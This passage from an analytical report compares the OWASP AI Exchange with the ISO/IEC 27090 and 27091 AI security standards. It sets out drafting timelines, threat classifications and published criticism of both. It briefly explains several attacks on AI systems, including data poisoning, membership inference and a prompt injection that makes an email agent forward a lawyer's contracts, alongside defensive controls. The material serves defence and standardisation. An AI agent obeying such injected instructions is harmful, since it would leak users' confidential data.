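In 2026 the Exchange also began working on coordination outside the formal standards bodies. On 21 April, the Exchange and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, convened an invitation-only forum in Arlington, where MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) began. *SANS Institute's Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) describes MOSAIC as a way to coordinate the guidance that defenders use. According to *OWASP's MOSAIC*, it aims to reduce duplicate work, inconsistencies and gaps.

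*Center for Internet Security's MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* lists charter members including NIST, the US standards agency, and the Cloud Security Alliance, which has a category A liaison with SC 27. ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC are not on the list. Agreement within MOSAIC could therefore reach ISO through the coalition's members, but it would have to go through the same working groups and ballots as any other text.

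The members also compete to some extent. In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* (May 2026), van der Veer urged the board to approve a GitHub project for MOSAIC quickly, before another member set one up, calling this "OWASP's window of opportunity".

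## ISO/IEC 27090 and 27091: what they say and what can be traced to the Exchange

The best way to test whether the Exchange influenced 27090 and 27091 is to compare the texts, but this is only partly possible because ISO sells its standards and the public can see little more than titles, scopes and outlines. Much of the remaining public detail comes from ISO27001security, a website run by the company IsecT. Gary Hinson of IsecT has followed both standards through their drafts and often criticises them.

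### The drafting of 27090

WG 4 started work on 27090 in 2022. The comment period on the committee draft closed on 21 March 2024, according to Genorma. ISO/IEC (2025) issued the DIS in April 2025, and the ballot on it closed on 10 July, according to ISS. ISO registered the final draft on 12 March 2026 and published the standard on 14 October.

The committee draft's title referred to "security threats and failures" in AI systems, the DIS title only to threats, and the final draft's title to "threats and compromises". In June 2026, DIN's German title for the final draft still used "Fehlern", the word for failures. "Compromises" describes the contents better than "failures", because a system can fail from a bug, but "compromise" normally means that someone has broken into it or tampered with it.

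The published title also drops the words "Guidance for". This has no practical effect, since ISO still describes 27090 as guidance.

### The threats in 27090

The standard has three main clauses, according to ISO27001security. Clause 5 applies general information security to AI, clause 6 describes the types of compromise, and clause 7 covers mitigations and how they affect threats and one another. A mitigation for one threat can make another threat harder to counter. For example, removing identifying details from training data protects the people in it but can make a poisoned record harder to trace to its source.

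Annex A maps attacks to the stages of the AI life cycle and to the assets they affect. Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks. Annex C is about federated machine learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data.

The standard covers at least a dozen threats. The table explains the main ones and shows where each appears in the Exchange's threat framework, as van der Veer presented it in February 2024.

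| Threat | What the attacker does | Route in the Exchange's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Plants or alters training data to change what the model learns | Development |
| Model poisoning | Alters the model itself, or a ready-made model that others build on | Development or runtime |
| Evasion | Crafts an input that leads the model to a wrong decision | Model input |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a particular person's record was in the training data | Model input |
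| Model inversion | Reconstructs training data from the model's outputs | Model input |
| Model theft | Copies the model by breaking in or by collecting many of its answers | Model input, development or runtime |
| Prompt injection | Writes instructions that change how the model behaves | Model input |
| Output injection | Gets the model to produce text that attacks the software receiving it | Runtime |

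Each threat gets about a page on the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. A bank with a fraud-detection model could work through data poisoning in the same order. A thief might label a certain kind of fraudulent payment as legitimate in the training data. The model would then let those payments through, though its overall accuracy might hardly change. The bank could detect this by comparing the labels with confirmed reports of fraud. It could mitigate it by restricting who can edit the data and keeping a clean copy for retraining.

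### The Exchange's threat model

The Exchange classifies threats by the attacker's route and by the harm they do. According to OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview*, attackers want to disclose information, deceive users or disrupt the system. OWASP divides these goals into six impacts. Three are leaks: of training or test data, of the model's design or parameters, and of users' input. The other three are manipulated behaviour, an unavailable model, and damage to assets that are not specific to AI.

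Classifying threats in both ways is useful because several routes can lead to the same harm. An attacker can obtain training data by hacking the database during development or by querying the finished model, so a company that secures only the database is still exposed to the second route. Some attacks also combine several steps. An attacker might steal a model, test inputs on the copy until one fools it, and then use that input on the real system.

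Van der Veer's 2024 slides sort the controls into five groups:

- **Governance**, such as training staff and including AI in the company's security programme.
- **Technical IT security**, such as protecting stored models and limiting how many questions a user can ask.
- **Data science controls**, such as training the model to resist misleading inputs, or filtering those inputs out.
- **Limits on data**, including how much the organisation collects and how long it keeps it.
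- **Limits on the effects of bad behaviour**, such as human oversight and restricted permissions for the model.

The last group is important because the other controls can fail. OWASP calls this assumption "zero model trust", meaning an organisation should plan for a model that attackers can mislead or that leaks data.

### ISO/IEC 27091 and the privacy of models

Work on the privacy standard began on 3 February 2023, according to DIN. Comments on its second working draft closed on 25 March 2024, four days after those on the committee draft of 27090, so the privacy standard was about one stage behind. The DIS followed in December 2025, and its ballot ended on 26 February 2026, according to ISS. ISO registered the final draft in July 2026. 27090 took seven months to go from that stage to publication. At the same pace, 27091 would appear in February 2027.

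According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27091*, clause 5 of the DIS sets out a framework for privacy analysis based on ordinary risk management. A hospital that trains a model on patient records would first identify a risk, such as the model revealing who had been a patient. It would then analyse how likely and harmful that is, evaluate whether it can accept the risk, and if not, treat it, perhaps by adding a control or leaving out some of the data.

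Clause 6 covers the privacy of the model itself, including the threats of membership inference, model inversion, poisoning and training data extraction. Clause 7 covers privacy engineering, which means building protections into each stage of the life cycle. The document also has a template for describing a use case.

Several of these threats also appear in 27090, and both standards discuss federated learning. The privacy standard, 27091, goes further on consent, on techniques such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), and on insider risk, which 27090 covers only briefly. It refers readers to 27090 for wider security issues, so an organisation that trains models on personal data would have reason to use both.

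The Exchange divides privacy controls in a similar way. Van der Veer listed four types in 2024. Three are security controls that protect personal data, minimise it or limit the effects of the model's behaviour. The fourth protects individual rights. It includes checking that the organisation uses data only for a valid purpose, arranging consent, and letting people see, correct or erase their data.

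The last type can be compared with the draft of 27091. In IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27091 AI privacy DIS* (2025), Hinson complains that the draft does not deal adequately with people who withdraw consent and want their data removed from training. This is a hard problem, since deleting a record from a database does not remove what a model has already learned from it. If the Exchange had shaped 27091 closely, one might expect the draft to cover consent and erasure more fully. The gap is weak evidence against close influence, though, because Hinson based his comments on "a brief skim-reading". Fuller coverage would not have proved much either, since data protection law already gives people many of these rights and two privacy guides would probably both include them.

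### Membership inference in the three documents

Membership inference appears in all three documents. It works because a model is often more confident about records it was trained on than about similar ones it was not. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on cancer patients, to predict how they will respond to a drug. An attacker who knows a man's age and test results submits them to the model. If the model is 99% confident, but only about 80% confident for similar people, the man's record was probably in the training data, which would mean he has had cancer.

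The Exchange describes the attack in much the same way, as feeding in a person's data and "looking at the details of the model output". Van der Veer's slides group it with model inversion under leaks of training data, and list fines, legal costs and the loss of customers among the consequences. Several controls on the slides would help against it. The hospital could hide the model's confidence, limit the number of queries or train a smaller model, which has less room to memorise individual records.

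ISO/IEC 27090 covers the attack in about a page, with the usual description, consequences and countermeasures. ISO27001security also groups it with model inversion as a way to identify training data. The exact definition, the recommended measures and any source cited for them are behind the paywall.

The draft of 27091 includes membership inference among the threats to a model's privacy. For this group of threats, IsecT lists limits on access, anonymisation, pseudonymisation, and filtering of inputs and outputs as controls. Filtering the output could include hiding the confidence score, as in the Exchange. Pseudonymisation would give little protection in the hospital example, because the attacker never needs to submit the man's name.

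The three documents agree on what membership inference is, but this is weak evidence that any of them influenced another, because academic researchers had described the attack by 2017, five years before the Exchange began.

### The claim of 70 pages

According to OWASP, the Exchange contributed 70 pages to 27090, which would be about a third of the Exchange's length at the time. But the whole DIS has only 46 pages in the edition sold in Germany. BSI's *Draft ISO/IEC 27090* (2025) has 56, perhaps because BSI added its own cover and comment pages. Both counts include definitions and a bibliography, and the entries on a dozen or so threats take up only about a page each.

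The committee therefore can't have adopted 70 pages unchanged. The figure must refer to the amount of text that the Exchange offered. The experts may have condensed it, used it as background or rejected most of it, and the page counts can't show which.

All eight threats in the table were in the Exchange's framework by February 2024. Output injection perhaps most strongly suggests the Exchange's influence, because it is less obvious than poisoning or evasion. Annex A of 27090 also resembles a matrix in van der Veer's slides that sorts threats by life cycle stage and affected asset. But both similarities could have arisen independently, since security experts have long dealt with injection attacks on ordinary software, and a committee that uses a life cycle model from 5338 could easily decide to map attacks to it.

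Van der Veer presented the slides a month before comments on the committee draft closed, when the draft was probably already in circulation. The timing therefore doesn't show whether the Exchange's list influenced the draft or the two developed together.

They may also share sources. NIST has published a classification of attacks on AI, and MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs a public catalogue of them called ATLAS. A reference page called *model inversion* quotes NIST, MITRE and the Exchange. MITRE describes attackers who exploit confidence scores to recover training data, and the Exchange describes attackers who adjust their input to maximize the model's confidence. If 27090 explains model inversion through confidence scores, that explanation could have come from MITRE, the Exchange or the research behind both.

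A definition of data poisoning provides better evidence. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) adapts it from the DIS of 27090 and lists the changes, so a reader can reconstruct the original. In the DIS, the attacker manipulates "data that the model uses to train to affect the AI system's behaviour". *prEN 18282* also gives "causative attack" as another name, apparently from the DIS.

The Exchange's entry on data poisoning appears to be very close to this definition. It describes an attacker who manipulates data that the model uses to learn, to affect the algorithm's behaviour, and also mentions "causative attacks". The awkward phrase "uses to train" would make sense as an edit of "uses to learn". This is the best public sign of shared wording, but it is only one definition, and the Exchange could have taken it from the committee or from an older source.

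Influence in that direction is plausible. An early version of the Exchange on OWASP's website urged experts to contribute because "standard makers are using this document as input as we speak". The same page listed tasks "requiring access to ISO/IEC documents". Those documents may have been published standards rather than drafts, but OWASP clearly wanted the Exchange to take account of ISO's work as well as contribute to it.

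The bibliography of 27090 might help to trace other sources. It has more than 100 references, according to IsecT's *AI security standard at FDIS* (2026), but the free descriptions of the standard don't list them. A reference to the Exchange would show that the committee knew the text, but not that the committee copied any of it. The lack of a reference would prove even less, as with the European draft.

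### Criticism of the standards

Hinson mainly objects that 27090 concentrates on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and gives little attention to design flaws, bugs, power failures and insiders. He also thinks its emphasis on detecting attacks is misleading, because some controls, such as encrypted storage, work even when nobody notices an attack.

Part of the answer is that general security standards already cover much of this. ISO's summary of 27090 says established cybersecurity practices "remain essential", and the Exchange and the European draft take the same approach. This answer works well for power failures, but less well for a data scientist who has permission to edit the training data and secretly poisons it, because access controls don't stop someone with legitimate access. The measures against poisoning in 27090 could still help, since a false record does the same damage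 whoever planted it. For bugs and drift, an organisation can use the verification and continuous validation processes in 5338.

Hinson also objects that 27090 neglects the use of AI for defence and harm to people outside the organisation that owns the AI system. Both subjects matter, but a standard on attacks against AI systems can reasonably leave them out.

His view of 27091 is similar. He calls its scope "rather academic and constrained" and thinks other subjects deserve more attention, including the gradual loss of control over personal information and the use of AI for fraud. He also asks what will happen to valuable models and data if an AI company collapses or another company takes it over. That question is closer to the standard's purpose than AI-assisted fraud is, because a new owner could use personal data in ways people never agreed to. Even so, he finds the draft's generic advice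 useful for people who design AI systems.

There has been little public reaction to 27090 since October. On 19 October 2026, ISO27001security announced its publication in a short notice that mainly quoted the standard's objective. By the end of the month, Hinson had updated the site's main page on 27090. In 2025 ISO27001security had complained about unclear terms in the drafts, asking whether "security failures" were vulnerabilities, incidents or something else. The page no longer includes that complaint, perhaps because the scope no longer uses the word "failures". Hinson still objects that the standard disregards accidents and insiders, but he has added the qualifier "largely".

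### Slow drafting and AI agents

Hinson also criticised the pace of the work in IsecT's *AI security standard 27090*, published in June 2026, where he compared ISO's procedure to a "sausage machine". He acknowledged that AI is very difficult to standardise, because the risks change daily and an ISO standard takes three years or more. ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years.

This is a particular problem for AI agents, which few companies used when WG 4 began its work in 2022. The public outline of 27090 has no clause or annex on agents, though the full text may discuss them. Many of the threats still apply to agents, especially prompt injection. Suppose an agent manages a lawyer's email, and an attacker sends a message with hidden instructions to forward every contract. The same method is used against chatbots, but the result here is much worse because the agent can forward the contracts. Advice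 on recognising prompt injection would help the lawyer's firm, but the firm would also need to decide what the agent may do without asking.

The Exchange offers more guidance here. It recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible and having people oversee important actions. It also warns against letting the model decide who has access to what, because an injected instruction could change its decision. To explain leaks of sensitive data, it uses the "lethal trifecta", which it credits to the software developer Simon Willison. Such a leak requires three conditions: an attacker can get text into the model, the model or a connected agent has access to sensitive data, and there is a way to send that data out. The law firm could block this kind of leak by removing any one of them, for example by preventing the agent from emailing unknown addresses.

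OWASP has continued to add material on agents. OWASP's *2. Input threats* has an entry on attackers who forge or alter the structured messages that agents use. Poireault (2026) reports in *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* that OWASP released a separate framework in June 2026 that helps organisations check whether their governance of agents is keeping up with their use of them.
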